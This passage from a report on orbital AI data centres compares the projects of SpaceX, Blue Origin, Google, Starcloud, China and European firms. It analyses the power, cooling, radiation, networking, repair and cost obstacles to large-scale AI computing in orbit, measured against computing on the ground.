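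Kyber Galaxy may also matter to Europe as a product. Nvidia and SpaceX want to turn it into a reference architecture, a standard design on which other space companies can build. A European manufacturer could save years of work by using it, but would be building on a design that its largest competitor had shaped. So far Nvidia has named no customer for it except SpaceX. In March 2026 Nvidia announced a smaller computer for orbital data centres, the Space-1 Vera Rubin Module. Via Satellite's *Nvidia Launches New Chips for Space Missions* (2026) lists six companies that were then working with Nvidia on their missions: Aetherflux, Axiom Space, Kepler Communications, Planet, Sophia Space and Starcloud. Five are American and Kepler is Canadian; the list does not include EDGX.

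### Blue Origin

Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, applied to the FCC on 19 March 2026 for a license for Project Sunrise (EvoDefence, *Orbital compute briefing*, 2026). The system would have 51,600 satellites in sun-synchronous orbit, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). The FCC had not approved Project Sunrise when it authorized Starmind eight months later.

Blue Origin has not launched any of these satellites. It plans to deploy its TeraWave communications network first, starting in the fourth quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Seeks FCC Authority for Orbital Data Center* (2026). TeraWave could carry data for Project Sunrise, as Starlink is to do for Starmind.

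Blue Origin has a large rocket, New Glenn, which can lift about 45 tonnes to low Earth orbit. But the FAA, the US agency that licenses launches, gives a limit of 12 launches a year from Cape Canaveral on its page *Blue Origin New Glenn*. Twelve full rockets would lift 540 tonnes a year. If the Sunrise satellites weighed two tonnes each, like AI1, launching them all at that rate would take about 190 years. Blue Origin can ask for a higher limit, and its satellites may be lighter. Even so, the gap between the number of satellites it has applied for and the number it can launch is much larger than SpaceX's, and a European government has little reason to treat the 51,600 satellites in its application as a forecast.

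### Google

Google has announced less than SpaceX but explained its plans in more detail. In November 2025 its researchers published a design for Project Suncatcher, a tight cluster of satellites that would work like one large computer. SpaceX would instead spread Starmind's satellites over many orbits and give each one a job it can do alone.

Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips that exchange data constantly. Short cables carry that data on the ground, but satellites would have to send it by laser. A laser beam spreads as it travels, so a distant satellite catches only a small part of the light and can receive less data per second. Google therefore proposes flying the satellites very close together. Its example design has 81 satellites at an altitude of 650 km, all within one kilometre of the cluster's centre, with neighbours only 100 to 200 metres apart. Each follows a slightly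 different orbit, so they circle around one another as the cluster goes round the Earth. The researchers calculated that small corrections would be enough to hold the formation. In a laboratory, they sent 800 gigabits per second in each direction between one pair of laser terminals.

They also tested the radiation tolerance of the AI chips Google designs, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), by putting one in a proton beam. They expected a shielded chip to receive about 750 rad over five years in orbit. The tested chip's memory, its most sensitive part, began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad, and the accumulated dose caused no permanent failure even at 15,000 rad, the highest they tried. So the chip should survive a five-year mission with some margin. However, a single particle can corrupt a calculation without damaging the chip. The researchers thought the rate of these errors was probably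 acceptable for answering users' questions, but they were less sure about training, where an unnoticed error can spread through weeks of work.

Beals (2026), in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*, announced on 1 October 2026 that Google's first prototype had launched. Google built it with the Earth-imaging company Planet, and it shared a SpaceX Falcon 9 with other customers' satellites. It holds four TPUs, and Rojas (2026), in *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*, explains that the mission will show how they cope with the launch, radiation and extreme temperatures. This is a better test than a proton beam because it combines these stresses. But one satellite can't test flying in formation or exchanging data with a neighbour, the parts of Google's design that nobody has tried. Google originally planned two prototypes by early 2027.

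Google has hired Blue Origin to launch the larger satellites that follow, as Beals announced on 19 November in *We're partnering with Blue Origin on our first heavy-lift Project Suncatcher launch* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Google Selects Blue Origin for 2029 Orbital AI Satellite Launch* (2026), the launch will take place in the first quarter of 2029, and each satellite should have about the computing capacity of one data-centre rack.

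Google has its own chips and far more money than any European space company, yet it does not expect to launch satellites of this size until 2029. Thales Alenia Space and Cisco have set their date only about a year later. If their project is comparable, they are promising to move nearly as fast as Google with far fewer resources. Google's example also shows that a company can run a serious programme without its own rocket if it can buy launches.

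### Starcloud

Starcloud is a start-up near Seattle that works only on orbital data centres. Its first satellite, Starcloud-1, weighed about 60 kg and flew on a Falcon 9 in November 2025. It carried an Nvidia H100, a GPU that data centres on the ground had bought by the hundreds of thousands. This was an advance because space computers usually rely on older or much weaker chips.

In orbit, the chip answered questions using Gemma, a small AI model that Google releases for free. Starcloud also used the chip to train NanoGPT, a program written for teaching, on the works of Shakespeare. A single chip on the ground can do this training in minutes. These tests prove that a modern GPU can work in orbit, but they provide little evidence of how long it will last, which matters more to anyone who has to pay for a replacement launch.

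In March 2026 Starcloud raised $170 million, about twice as much as private investors had put into the whole field between 2020 and that round. The earlier investment, about €70 million, was spread over nearly 30 companies in Europe, North America and Asia. *Europe is significantly behind in orbital calculations* (2026), a Ukrainian government space website's summary of ESPI's August report, notes that investors now value Starcloud and another American start-up, Cowboy Space, at more than $1 billion each.

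### China

The Three-Body Constellation is the main example in European warnings about China. A Chinese rocket launched its first 12 satellites in May 2025, half a year before Starcloud-1, and 2,800 are planned. Lahiri, in *China's lead in orbital data centres risks leaving Europe behind*, credits the launch to the start-up ADAspace, while Digital Watch's *China moves toward data centres in orbit* credits Zhejiang Lab, a research institute backed by the provincial government. ADAspace built the satellites, and Zhejiang Lab led the work on their computers.

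The satellites process data in orbit and pass them to one another by laser at up to 100 gigabits per second. Their developers put the combined computing power of all 12 at five quadrillion operations per second. One H100, the chip that Starcloud flew, performs between about 1.5 and 4 quadrillion simple operations per second, depending on the version and the counting method. The whole constellation therefore has roughly the computing power of one to three H100s. China leads in connecting satellites into a working network, which Starcloud did not attempt with its one satellite, but not in raw computing power.

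ADAspace has since used the satellites to control a robot on the ground, in a joint laboratory with Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The system had to receive data from the ground, decide what the robot should do and send the instruction back soon enough to be useful. The trial demonstrated computing for users on Earth on a tiny scale, and it goes beyond what ESA or EDGX have shown. But a robot needs little data or computing, so the trial provides almost no evidence about whether a chatbot for millions of people could work the same way.

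China in Space's *China's Space Enterprises Quietly Lead in-Space AI Compute Capabilities* argues that Americans have ignored these efforts while promoting their own plans. That complaint was fair in 2025, but the Starcloud and Google flights have weakened it. SpaceX, which gets most of the attention, still has no Starmind satellite to compare with the Chinese ones.

Apart from Three-Body, China mostly has announcements. Nayuta Space plans 12,500 computing satellites and a Shanghai company plans 1,000. Lahiri names five more organizations with constellations of their own, including the phone company China Mobile. The state-owned rocket and satellite maker CASC has a five-year plan for gigawatt-scale computing in space. One gigawatt would take more than 8,000 satellites the size of AI1. The documents behind the plan do not appear to have been formally published, and Euronews could not verify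 the claims.

Orbital Chenguang, a Beijing company, announced €7.4 billion of debt financing in April 2026, about 50 times what Starcloud had raised the month before. The two sums are not directly comparable, because Starcloud sold shares, whereas Orbital Chenguang must repay what it borrows, and lenders often agree to a large sum long before the borrower draws on it. Still, few young companies could arrange loans of this size without proven revenue, and Orbital Chenguang could hardly have done so without official approval.

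The Chinese government also encourages competing companies to work together. In June 2026, Beijing's city government and the Zhongguancun Science Park asked for project proposals. The city has also opened an innovation centre where rivals such as GalaxySpace and Landspace collaborate on chips, satellite computers and links to the ground. Tom's Hardware sees this as the main contrast with the US, where SpaceX is trying to do nearly everything itself. Europe resembles China in that nine organizations worked together on ASCEND, but no one is paying them to build the data centres.

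### Europe beside its rivals

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), which briefs members of the European Parliament, lists the US projects, the Chinese pilot satellites and ASCEND in one paragraph, so a reader could easily take them for comparable projects. The table separates what each has done from what it plans to do. A dash means there is no firm public figure or date.

| | Computing satellites launched | Money raised for orbital computing | Licence for a large constellation | Own launcher | Target date |
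|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | None | Not reported separately | Yes, up to 1 million satellites | Yes | First satellite in the second half of 2027 |
| Blue Origin | None | – | Applied for 51,600 | Yes | – |
| Google | 1 prototype | Google's own funds | No | No, buys from SpaceX and Blue Origin | Rack-sized satellites in early 2029 |
| Starcloud | At least 1 | $170 million in March 2026 | No | No, has used SpaceX | – |
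| China, Three-Body | 12 of 2,800 planned | – | – | Yes, Chinese rockets | – |
| Europe, EDGX | 2 computers on other companies' satellites | €2.3 million in August 2025 | No | No, has used SpaceX | Already flying |
| Europe, Thales Alenia Space and Cisco | None | Not announced | No | No, would buy launches | First capability by 2030 |

ESA's Φ-sat-2, which the British company Open Cosmos built, would add one more European satellite. The French start-up ALATYR plans orbital data centres that robots would assemble, an idea close to ASCEND's.

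Europe is weakest on money. It is better placed on launchers than the table suggests, because it has its own rockets, even though EDGX chose an American one. The licence matters less than the attention given to Starmind implies, because it costs little compared with a constellation.

### How ESPI measures the gap

ESPI published its report on 5 August 2026, before Google's prototype flew and before the FCC's decision. ESPI warned that the United States and China were developing computing in orbit much faster than Europe, and that Europe could come to depend on them for it. According to the Ukrainian summary, it cited as evidence the number of satellites China had launched and planned, China's successful tests, the value of the American start-ups, and Europe's lack of a strategy for going beyond studies and small demonstrations.

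*Constellating Compute*, an ESPI brief on Chinese policy, attributes China's progress to central plans, local incentives and support for private companies. According to Lahiri, the brief warns that if the gap grows wide enough, Europe could have to rely on others to process its own space data, and could even lose access to information from orbit.

These indicators all show Europe behind, but none of them measures computing. Announcing a plan for 2,800 satellites requires no hardware, and a start-up's value reflects investors' hopes for its earnings, which can fade quickly. Measured in chips, the gap is small. Starcloud's one GPU, Google's four TPUs and the rough equivalent of three GPUs on the Chinese satellites would together fill only a small part of a single 72-GPU rack. Europe's computers are weaker still, but it is behind by only a few chips, while one ordinary data centre has tens of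 thousands.

ESPI could make a strong case that today's hardware is the wrong measure, because satellites take years to build and the decisions that will matter in 2030 are being made now. Ten Starmind satellites would put 1.2 megawatts of computing into orbit, more than a thousand times the power of Starcloud's chip, and SpaceX could launch them within months of its first. If SpaceX comes anywhere near its schedule, Europe's small deficit will become very large by 2028.

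The size of that deficit would still not show how much Europe had lost. ESPI's fear about space data concerns edge computing, which needs little power and for which Europe has working products. The billion-dollar valuations and the million-satellite licence relate to general AI computing in orbit, which nobody has yet shown to be profitable. Europe could fall far behind in general AI computing and still be able to process its own satellites' images. Better measures of the danger ESPI describes would be how many European satellites can process their data on board or send it to a European computer in orbit, and how long a coastguard has to wait for the result.

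### Why Starcloud is an American company

Starcloud's founders are Europeans, including its chief executive, Philip Johnston, and Ezra Feilden, an engineer who had worked on satellites for Airbus. Supporters of a European programme therefore see it as a company Europe might have had. European founders who move to the US usually say they did so for the money, and the figures give this explanation considerable support.

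Starcloud's $170 million is about 60 times what EDGX raised seven months earlier. This exaggerates the gap, because EDGX was raising its first significant money and Starcloud also began with much smaller sums. Across the space sector, though, McKinsey's *Is Europe still on the launchpad?* found that public spending and private investment both grew more slowly in Europe than in the US and China over the past five years. McKinsey also blames fragmentation, which for a founder means many small national customers instead of one large one.

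Lack of money can't be the whole explanation, since European space companies sometimes raise large amounts. The Exploration Company, a Franco-German start-up developing a cargo capsule for space stations, raised $160 million in November 2024, almost as much as Starcloud. ReOrbit, the Finnish company behind one of the two Space Clouds, raised €45 million in 2025. Both sell something that governments already want to buy. The Exploration Company has a contract with ESA, and ReOrbit makes satellites for countries that want to control their own. European investors will evidently fund space hardware when they expect a public customer. They have been much slower to invest in general AI computing in orbit, which would depend on private customers choosing satellites over data centres on the ground.

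Access to technology explains even less. EDGX stayed in Belgium and bought its chips from Nvidia and its launches from SpaceX, the same suppliers Starcloud used. Starcloud did not have to move to the US to put one GPU in orbit, though a company with bigger ambitions would gain more from being there, because its potential customers would include the largest cloud providers and the world's richest defence ministry.

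If Europe lacks customers, grants for start-ups will not be enough to keep the next Starcloud there. ESPI's August report recommends both a competition to support such companies and early contracts from ESA and the EU for processing data in space. The contracts would probably help these companies more. EDGX's €1.1 million order from a satellite operator was worth nearly half of its funding round, and a public order of €11 million, ten times as large, would cost only about five times as much as the ASCEND study.

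## Can AI computing on a large scale work in orbit?

Starcloud and Google have each put only a handful of modern AI chips into orbit. A system on the scale of a large ground data centre would need hundreds of thousands, with no technician to replace the ones that fail. No law of physics rules this out. Power and heat mostly determine how big and heavy the satellites have to be. Repairing hardware and linking satellites to train a large model are harder problems, because nobody has demonstrated the engineering they require.

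### Power

Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers about 1,361 watts per square metre, so panels that are 30% efficient need about 2,450 square metres for one megawatt of computing and 2.45 square kilometres for one gigawatt.

Real satellites would need more panel area. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, estimates 5,640 square metres per megawatt. Pumps, lasers and controls add a quarter to the load. The panels in the study yield only 300 watts per square metre when new, and they lose 15% of that by the end of the mission.

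How much battery capacity a satellite needs depends on its orbit. An ordinary orbit at 550 km takes 95 minutes, up to 36 of them in the Earth's shadow. Based on Turyshev's ranges, a one-megawatt satellite would need roughly 6 to 15 tonnes of batteries to keep running in the dark, depending on how deeply the operator drains them. The batteries would go through about 5,500 charging cycles a year, and the satellite would need about two thirds more solar panels to charge them in sunlight.

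A dawn-dusk orbit avoids most of this by keeping the satellite in almost constant sunlight. The plane of an ordinary orbit would drift away from the line between day and night as the Earth travels round the Sun. But the pull of the Earth's bulge at the equator slowly turns the plane. At the right tilt, the plane turns exactly once a year and keeps facing the Sun.

The alignment is not perfect, because the Earth's axis is tilted. At 600 km, a satellite stays in sunlight throughout its orbit as long as the Sun is at least 66 degrees from the orbital plane. In one season the angle falls to about 59 degrees, and the satellite then spends up to about 20 minutes of each orbit in shadow. The operator can add batteries to cover those minutes or slow the chips down.

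SpaceX appears to have given its satellite more power since June, when it announced a peak of 150 kilowatts for the chips. Jin (2026), in *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт*, reported in October that each satellite would have more than 250 kilowatts of solar panels and a wingspan of over 75 metres. At 30% efficiency, 250 kilowatts of panels would cover about 610 square metres, which would fit that wingspan as a strip 75 metres long and 8 metres wide. They should also be able to run Nvidia's 72-GPU computer. But at today's 100 watts per kilogram, the panels would weigh 2.5 tonnes, more than the whole satellite would weigh at the 70 kilowatts per ton SpaceX gave in June.

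### Heat

In a vacuum, a satellite can get rid of its heat only by emitting infrared light. How much a radiator can emit follows from the Stefan–Boltzmann law:

P = εσAT⁴

P is the heat emitted, in watts. The emissivity, ε, measures how well the surface emits heat, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect emitter. σ is a constant of nature, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. A is the emitting area in square metres, and T is the surface temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273).

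At 300 kelvins (27 °C) and an emissivity of 0.9, each square metre of surface emits 413 watts, so radiating one megawatt requires about 2,420 square metres. A flat radiator emits from both sides, so a panel of about 1,200 square metres is enough, half the area of the ideal solar panels. One gigawatt requires 1.2 square kilometres of radiator.

The heat a radiator emits rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so a slightly hotter radiator can be much smaller. The last column of the table adds Turyshev's allowances: the total load is 1.25 megawatts, other parts of the spacecraft block 15% of the radiator's view, and each square metre absorbs 150 watts from the Sun, the Earth and the satellite itself.

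| Radiator temperature | Two-sided radiator for 1 MW of computing, ideal | With Turyshev's allowances |
|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27 °C) | 1,210 m² | 3,100 m² |
| 350 K (77 °C) | 650 m² | 1,250 m² |
| 370 K (97 °C) | 520 m² | 940 m² |
| 400 K (127 °C) | 380 m² | 650 m² |

The allowances affect a cool radiator most. At 300 kelvins, absorbed heat offsets 43% of the heat the radiator emits, compared with 23% at 350 kelvins. A realistic design therefore has to run hot, and Turyshev chose 350 kelvins.

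The chips limit how hot the radiator can get. Heat flows only from hot to cold, so the temperature has to fall at each step from the chip through the coolant to the radiator. Van Berkel (2026) reports in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* that Musk has said GPUs are designed to run at 370 kelvins, or 97 °C. If the total drop is 25 degrees, a chip at that temperature allows a radiator at 72 °C, just below the temperature Turyshev chose. With the same drop, a radiator at 400 kelvins, or 127 °C, would need chips at about 150 °C, which is too hot for today's AI chips.

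Even below their temperature limit, chips waste more electricity as they get hotter. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes spreading the chips across the backs of the solar panels, so that heat travels only a short distance and the satellite needs no pumps. The chips would then run cooler, leak less current and reach somewhat higher speeds. But they would also be farther apart, which makes exchanging data slower and takes more power, so most designers put the chips together in one box.

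Small meteoroids and debris can also puncture a radiator that carries coolant, and the risk grows with the radiator's area. If a radiator of 100 square metres has a 95% chance of lasting five years without a puncture, one of 1,250 square metres has only a 53% chance. Designers have to divide large radiators into sections that valves can shut off, which adds weight.

ESPI's *Data Centres in Space* (2025) calls dissipating gigawatts of heat in orbit a daunting engineering task. This is easier if each satellite handles its own share. On Turyshev's assumptions, a satellite that produces 250 kilowatts of heat needs about 250 square metres of radiator at 350 kelvins, which could fit on a spacecraft the size of AI1. Van Berkel thinks the simple cooling on today's Starlink satellites could plausibly extend to 100 kilowatts, though that estimate leaves out absorbed heat and the temperature drop between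 the chip and the radiator.

Weight is a bigger concern than area. Turyshev estimates 34 to 59 kg for each kilowatt of computing, including 29 kg for the panels and radiators, while SpaceX's June figure works out at 14 kg in total. Turyshev is probably too pessimistic about SpaceX, which already builds satellites at around 20 kg per kilowatt of solar power, judging by Google's estimates for the Starlink V2 mini. But the V2 mini does not carry a half-ton AI computer. To reach 14 kg, SpaceX would have to add one and still cut the weight per kilowatt by almost a third.

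### Radiation

Radiation slowly builds up electric charge in a chip's insulating layers until the chip stops working properly. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals et al., 2025) reports that the chip in Google's proton-beam test withstood far more than the 750 rad expected over five years in orbit.

That margin depends on shielding equivalent to 10 millimetres of aluminium. Turyshev puts the five-year dose at about 5,000 rad in a similar orbit with about 3.5 millimetres of shielding. That is well above the 2,000 rad at which the chip's memory began to show irregularities. At 1,200 km the estimate is 12,000 to 20,000 rad, and Google tested the chip only to 15,000. ASCEND's data centre, at 1,400 km, would therefore need thick shielding.

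Thick shielding is possible but heavy. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) estimates a radiation dose of about 1,000 rad a year at an altitude of 1,600 km behind 20 millimetres of water and aluminium. The water also serves as coolant. Ten millimetres of aluminium weighs 27 kg per square metre, so a box one metre on each side would add about 160 kg. A two-tonne satellite could carry that, but it would take a good part of the weight left for the computer.

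Sudden errors caused by single particles are harder to shield against. In Google's test, the chip produced a silent error, a wrong result without any warning, about once every 17 rad of radiation. In orbit, that would be about nine a year per chip. Most users would never notice these errors. The researchers estimated that if a chip answered one request per second, about one answer in 3 million would be affected.

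Training is much more sensitive. At Google's rate, 100,000 chips would produce a silent error about every 36 seconds, and each error could corrupt the model that all the chips are training. The memory also had errors that the chip could detect but not correct, about three a year at the orbital dose. These are easier to deal with because the operator knows they have occurred.

The test leaves some doubt about the real rates. The beam could deliver a five-year dose in under a minute, and slower exposure can have different effects. It also contained only protons, while cosmic rays include heavier particles that can destroy a circuit outright. Google can now check the predictions in orbit with its prototype satellite, although the satellite's four chips are too few to measure rare failures well.

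Spacecraft have traditionally used radiation-hardened chips, but van Berkel rules them out for AI because they are slower and several generations behind. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) instead recommends protecting ordinary chips in layers: error-correcting memory, repeated runs of critical calculations, and software that checks the results and regularly saves progress. These protections take time away from useful work. Saving less often recovers some of that time, but more work has to be repeated after each crash.

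### Answering requests

A satellite can answer requests without much help from others. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up about one or two terabytes. The ground version of Nvidia's 72-GPU rack has about 20 terabytes of fast memory, so one satellite could hold the whole model. If the satellite fails, another can repeat its unfinished requests, usually within seconds. Van Berkel estimates that a handful of racks could run eight copies of such a model, and thinks the work could realistically fit on single satellites soon. Nvidia advertises Kyber Galaxy for "inference", which means running a trained model to answer requests.

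Laser links to the ground are slower on average than their peak speeds suggest. Experimental lasers have sent 100 to 200 gigabits per second from orbit, but a satellite is in view of a given network of ground stations only part of the time, and clouds can block the beam. Turyshev assumes that a satellite has a station in view 20% of the time and that each station has clear skies half the time. A 100-gigabit laser then averages 7 gigabits per second with one station, 13 with four and 14 with eight. Adding stations soon stops helping because it reduces the time lost to clouds, but not the time when no station is in view.

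Chatbot text would use a small fraction of a satellite's link to the ground. Turyshev calculates that a 100-kilowatt satellite with a 200-gigabit-per-second laser link and four ground stations could exchange 148 gigabytes with the ground for every kilowatt-hour of computing. If a chatbot answer takes 0.3 watt-hours and five kilobytes, a kilowatt-hour of answers would take 17 megabytes.

Turyshev nevertheless considers interactive services poor candidates for orbit if they depend heavily on data stored on the ground. This is a good objection to a service that constantly fetches large files, but a weak one to an ordinary chatbot. A chatbot's main problem is staying connected all the time, because users won't wait for the next ground station to come into view. It needs relay satellites, which SpaceX has in Starlink.

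### Training a large model

An operator would train one large model on many satellites by putting a copy of the model on each satellite and giving each satellite a different part of the training text. After every step, the satellites have to average their calculated corrections to the model, and none can start the next step until it has the result.

On the ground, cables carry data quickly between racks. Van Berkel assumes that each rack has 72 links of 800 gigabits per second, or 57.6 terabits per second in total. A Starlink laser carries 100 gigabits per second, and van Berkel assumes four or six lasers per satellite, which would give a satellite about a hundredth of a rack's capacity.

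The gap is even wider in a large network, because each satellite is linked only to its neighbours and most data has to pass through many others. Van Berkel compares 8,000 ground racks with 8,000 satellites, about a gigawatt of computing in each case. The ground network can carry 28,800 terabytes per second from one half to the other, while the satellites can carry 2.25 terabytes per second in a flat grid and 10 in a cube of 20 by 20 by 20.

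Van Berkel gives the example of a trillion-parameter model that processes a million tokens, or pieces of words, at each step. The 8,000 racks need about 3 milliseconds for the calculation. They then have to exchange about 12 terabytes, which takes under half a millisecond on the ground, 1.2 seconds in the cube and more than 5 seconds in the flat grid. The satellites would spend over 99% of their time waiting for data. Van Berkel roughly estimates that training would be at least 100 times more expensive, and thinks that even ten years would be optimistic for making it competitive.

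That may be too pessimistic. Developers can process more text in each step and exchange corrections less often, and Meta used up to 16 million tokens per step for its largest Llama 3 model. Google also believes it can reach about 10 terabits per second on each laser link, a hundred times Starlink's speed, by sending 24 colours of light at once, each carrying 400 gigabits per second. The receiving satellite needs more than a hundred times as much light for this as it would get over a 5,000 km link, so the satellites must be within about 300 km of each other.

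With both changes, each step would take about 48 milliseconds of calculation and 12 to 53 milliseconds of data exchange. The satellites would still be slower than a ground cluster, but no longer by a factor of hundreds. This estimate is optimistic because it leaves out delays along the way and the repeated transfers across the middle of the network that common averaging methods require.

Google's laboratory link reached less than a tenth of the target speed. SpaceX has announced a throughput of 10 terabits per second for its 250-kilowatt satellites, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Unveils 250 kW Starlink Gen3 AI Satellites Featuring 10 Tbps Throughput* (2026). But throughput usually means the total across all of a satellite's links, so a single laser may carry much less.

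Van Berkel's 8,000 satellites would also have to fly a few hundred metres apart without shading one another's solar panels, and keep 32,000 to 48,000 laser beams on target. If debris hit one satellite, the fragments could destroy its neighbours.

An operator could reduce the number of laser links by building larger spacecraft. ESPI compared two gigawatt systems, one with 6,700 spacecraft of 150 kilowatts each and the other with 96 of 10 megawatts each. A 10-megawatt spacecraft could connect about 80 racks by cable, but on Turyshev's figures it would need about 56,000 square metres of solar panels, the area of eight football pitches, and robots would have to assemble it in orbit. The largest training runs already use tens of megawatts, so they would still need several of these spacecraft linked by laser.

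### Repair and replacement

Technicians can replace a failed chip on the ground but not in orbit. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest that the simplest solution is to launch each satellite with spare chips.

The number of spares needed is uncertain because no operator has published failure rates for a large number of AI chips in orbit. Experience on the ground gives a rough idea. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs, faults in the GPUs or their memory interrupted training about 200 times in 54 days, which is equivalent to faults in about 8% of the chips a year. Some of these chips probably worked again after a restart, so the rate of permanent failure should be lower. If 8% did fail permanently each year, a satellite with 72 GPUs would lose about 24 in five years.

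A satellite that answers requests can tolerate chip failures fairly well. The operator can divide the GPUs into groups that each run their own copy of a model, so that a dead chip disables only one group. A broken pump or a collision with debris is worse, because it can disable the entire satellite. Turyshev calculates that a constellation would deliver 79% of its planned computing over five years if 10% of its satellites failed each year, and 63% if 20% did.

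Chips also become outdated. Starlink satellites last about five years, and companies usually expect to use AI chips for about four to six, so the two lifetimes roughly match. But the owner of a ground data centre can install new chips and keep the building, power supply and cooling system. A satellite operator has to replace the solar panels and radiators as well, even if they still work. A one-gigawatt constellation of satellites like AI1, with 120 kilowatts each, would need about 1,700 replacement satellites a year, and Starmind at full size would need 200,000.

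Robots could avoid this waste on larger spacecraft by replacing only the computers, though no robot has yet replaced a server in orbit. ESPI considers robotic maintenance critical to making orbital data centres viable. It found that its 10-megawatt units could compete only if the computers lasted at least three years and launch became much cheaper.

Canales concludes that launch capacity, cooling and chip life support "a pilot fleet at most". According to the radiator calculations, cooling does not justify that limit, since the necessary radiator area fits on satellites of the size SpaceX plans. Chip life is a stronger reason for doubt. A pilot fleet would be the best way to resolve that doubt, because engineers can only learn how a 72-GPU computer ages in orbit by leaving some there for several years.

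### Which work suits orbit now

Orbital computing is already well suited to processing data from other satellites. Weiss and colleagues estimate that two satellites jointly detecting wildfires would need about 228 billion operations per second, less than a five-thousandth of one H100's capacity. A satellite can easily power and cool a computer of that size, and Weiss and colleagues judge such systems technically feasible now. Turyshev also ranks this kind of work first, followed by computing on communications satellites, where the network already covers the cost of power, pointing and ground stations.

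Turyshev finds that the general computing jobs best suited to orbit are long calculations that need little data from the ground and can wait for a connection, such as simulations or rendering film scenes. Chatbots are also technically plausible if the operator has a relay network. But both need satellites of around 100 kilowatts to be worth doing on a large scale, and nobody has flown an AI computer of that size or shown that one can run for five years.

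Training the largest models in orbit is much further off. It would require thousands of satellites flying in close formation, connected by laser links faster than any Google has tested, even in a laboratory.

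## Would it cost less than computing on the ground?

Computing in orbit would cost more at today's prices. Most estimates from 2026 put general AI computing there at two and a half to three times the cost of the same computing on the ground. The gap could shrink a great deal if rockets and satellites become much cheaper and the chips last. Free electricity narrows it less than supporters suggest, because most of the cost of an AI data centre is chips, which cost the same wherever they run.

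### What one kilowatt costs

One kilowatt of computing on the ground costs about $37,600 over five years, roughly the life of a satellite in low orbit. This estimate comes from *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a cost model by Forethought, a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI. Chips and other computing hardware account for $25,600. The other $12,000 covers electricity, cooling, staff, taxes and a share of a building that lasts 20 years. An orbital operator needs the same chips, so it saves money only if the satellite, the launch and everything else cost less than $12,000.

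Building and launching the satellites currently costs far more. *Space Data Centers* (2026), by Filotico, Puteaux and colleagues at the space consultancy Novaspace, assumes that a satellite without its chips will cost $25,000 per kilowatt in the near future and $10,000 in the distant future. It describes even the first figure as lower than the builders of today's largest constellations achieve. The consultancy BCG estimates that launching one gigawatt at today's price of $1,500 per kg would cost about $30 billion, which implies a weight of about 20 kg per kilowatt.

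Failed chips add to the cost because they leave part of the satellite's power supply and radiators idle. Forethought assumes that 9% of the computing capacity fails each year, so 38% is gone after five years, and adds 38% to the cost of the satellite and launch. This overstates the cost, because most of those chips work for part of the five years. On average, about 80% of the capacity is available over that period, so 25% more hardware would make up the shortfall.

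Ground links are cheap for a chatbot. It exchanges 17 megabytes with the ground per kilowatt-hour, so one kilowatt of chips that is busy 80% of the time exchanges about 120 gigabytes a year. Even at a dollar per gigabyte, a relay network would cost only about $120 a year, or $600 over five years. But Turyshev also considers work that exchanges 15 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour, which would cost about $105,000 a year at the same price. Turyshev calculates that a relay service would have to charge less than one cent per gigabyte to cost less than dedicated ground stations at $10,000 per kilowatt.

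The table adds up these parts for a chatbot, with another 10% for insurance and operation.

| One kilowatt for five years | Near today's prices | After large price cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and other computing hardware | $25,600 | $25,600 |
| Satellite | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| Launch of 20 kg, at $1,500 and $150 per kg | $30,000 | $3,000 |
| Extra capacity to make up for failures | $13,800 | $3,300 |
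| Ground links | $600 | $600 |
| Insurance and operation | $9,500 | $4,200 |
| **Total in orbit** | **$104,500** | **$46,700** |
| **Total on the ground** | **$37,600** | **$37,600** |

In the first column, computing in orbit costs 2.8 times as much as computing on the ground. In the second, where launch is 90% cheaper and the satellite 60% cheaper, it still costs about a quarter more.

### Launch at European prices

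*What if AI data centres were put in space?* (Vale, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, puts the current launch price at several thousand euros per kg. ESA is aiming for €280 per kg with a future super-heavy rocket. The launch cost per kilowatt also depends on the satellite's mass.

| Weight per kilowatt | Launch at €3,000 per kg | Launch at €280 per kg |
|---|---|---|
| 14 kg (SpaceX's design target) | €42,000 | €3,900 |
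| 20 kg (BCG) | €60,000 | €5,600 |
| 40 kg (Turyshev's example) | €120,000 | €11,200 |

At a launch price of €3,000 per kilogram, launching even SpaceX's light satellite costs more than buying the same chips and running them on the ground for five years. At €280 per kilogram, an operator can afford to launch a light satellite, but launching a heavy one would take nearly all the money it can afford to spend. SpaceX does not say whether its figure of 70 kilowatts per ton is peak or average power. If it is peak power, the satellite weighs about 18 kg per kilowatt of average power, close to BCG's figure.

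### The most that free sunlight can save

One kilowatt of chips running constantly for five years, with 20% added for cooling and electrical losses, uses about 52,600 kilowatt-hours. That electricity costs €5,300 at €0.10 per kilowatt-hour and €10,500 at €0.20. Large users generally pay much less in the Nordic countries than in Germany or Italy.

Solar power in orbit can save at most the full cost of electricity on the ground. At €0.10 per kilowatt-hour, that saving is less than the €5,600 it would cost to launch 20 kg at ESA's target price, even before the cost of the satellite. At €0.20, about €4,900 remains after paying for the launch, roughly half of what Filotico and colleagues expect a satellite to cost in the distant future.

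SpaceX also says that its satellites need only about a tenth as much power for cooling as data centres on the ground. The 20% allowance already includes this advantage, which is worth less than €900 over five years at €0.10 per kilowatt-hour.

High European electricity prices help the case for orbit. Forethought's ground estimate is based mainly on American conditions. A European operator paying €0.10 more per kilowatt-hour would spend about €5,300 more, raising the ground total to roughly $44,000. Orbit would still cost slightly more, even after the large price cuts in the table.

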